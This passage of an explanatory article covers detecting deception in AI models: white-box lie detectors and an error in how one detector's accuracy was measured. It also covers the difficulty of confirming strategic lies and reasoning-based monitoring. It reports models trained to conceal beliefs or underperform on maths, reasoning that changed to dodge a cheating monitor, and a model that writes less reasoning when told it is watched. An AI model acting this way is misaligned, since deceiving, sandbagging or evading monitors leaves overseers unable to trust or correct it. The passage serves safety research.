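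FAR.AI, the organisation behind both studies, is fairly optimistic. Its deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that ordinary training makes it harder for a model to hide from a detector that reads its activations than from a monitor that reads its outputs. Training acts on outputs more directly than on activations, and a model needs its internal representations for other tasks, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. A simple classifier also has no goals, so it can't collude with the AI it monitors. But the team says research is "not there yet" for using these detectors in training as well as monitoring.

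### Can developers believe a detector's score?

If the outcome of training depends on whether a detector catches 70% or 95% of lies, developers have to measure that rate accurately, and on the kinds of lies that concern them. In an influential 2025 test, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a detector caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. In *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reran the test and found an error in how the published code set the detector's threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies it caught fell to 73.2%.

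In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a detector at 96% would have produced a mostly honest model, while 73% is in the range where models trained with GRPO switched to lying. The two teams used different data, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that an ordinary measurement error can determine whether developers get a mostly honest model or one that lies.

The institute's researchers then tested four detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The team also trained 13 models to conceal something. One believed that its user was a woman and chose feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, but if she asked, it said it had no information about her gender.

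The results below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| What the detector uses | Lies told on instruction | Models trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Activations while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

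The team set these detectors to flag about 1% of ordinary answers. If the best of the three also flagged 1% of honest answers in this test, its balanced accuracy of 0.65 means it caught about 31% of the lies. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, that detection rate is too low to deter lying, even by a model that doesn't try to evade the detector.

The scores fell even though nobody had trained these models to get past the detectors. The models probably differed from the detectors' training examples in much the same way as Hollinsworth and colleagues' mismatched data did. Training detectors on many kinds of concealment might help, and the institute's researchers recommend trying it.

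They think it plausible that a lie detector could contribute evidence to a wider audit, even if it only picks up something that tends to accompany lying. They consider it well out of reach for a detector to justify confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Training on a detector's verdicts requires more from the detector than contributing to an audit does, because a model may be able to lose a signal that merely accompanies lying while continuing to lie.

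### The shortage of confirmed deception

All these tests depend on what counts as a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody has enough examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Many supposed examples have another explanation.

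Some deceptive behaviour looks more like a reflex than a strategy. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any idea of what they believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of misleading her. To tell a reflex from a strategy, we can change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts to what the other person believes.

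In other cases, the AI may be playing a role. In one widely used test, a prompt casts the AI as a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It may have been writing lies for a character, as a novelist does, without trying to fool anyone. A detector trained on such examples may learn to recognise fiction instead of deception.

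A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. If it believed this, it wasn't lying, and a detector that didn't flag the claim would be right, even though the test would count this as a miss.

The institute built its 13 models to try to deal with this. Its researchers had looked at seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. For their own models, the researchers kept only examples where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, then checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. For instance, a model trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, some disguised as other kinds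 of puzzle.

This makes the labels more trustworthy, but researchers can confirm that a model is lying only if they already have some way to detect the lie. They can therefore test detectors only on models whose lies they can already detect, and these may not include the models that developers worry about most.

### Reading a model's reasoning

For now, lies are most visible in a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their thinking before they answer, and another AI can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Did you lie?*, a judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to conceal, far better than the other detectors, partly because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

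Training can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. In experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Cundy and Gleave describe, a monitor penalised models whenever their reasoning contained a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than previous models. Gizmodo quotes the company's safety document as describing a "substantial decrease". In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately less reasoning. According to OpenAI, models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

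OpenAI cautions that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, so they mostly show what the model can do, not what it tends to do. The company has seen no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions, and gave this kind of result as a reason for releasing the model.

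That last finding is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI could recognise violations without using the model's reasoning. Otherwise, a model that revealed less in its reasoning would appear to behave better.

OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously. Tomek Korbak, who works there, wrote in a post reported by The Stack that he was "deeply worried" because monitoring written reasoning is a core part of the company's safety strategy and currently has no good substitute. The company was still investigating why the reasoning had become less informative, so there is no basis yet for blaming training against a monitor.

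The institute's researchers relied on written reasoning to confirm that their models were lying. If newer models reveal less of their reasoning, whatever the cause, it will be harder both to monitor them and to find confirmed lies for training and testing other detectors. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts written reasoning as a sound source of labels for the models of 2025, but warns that using it would mean labeling any deception a model didn't write down as honest.
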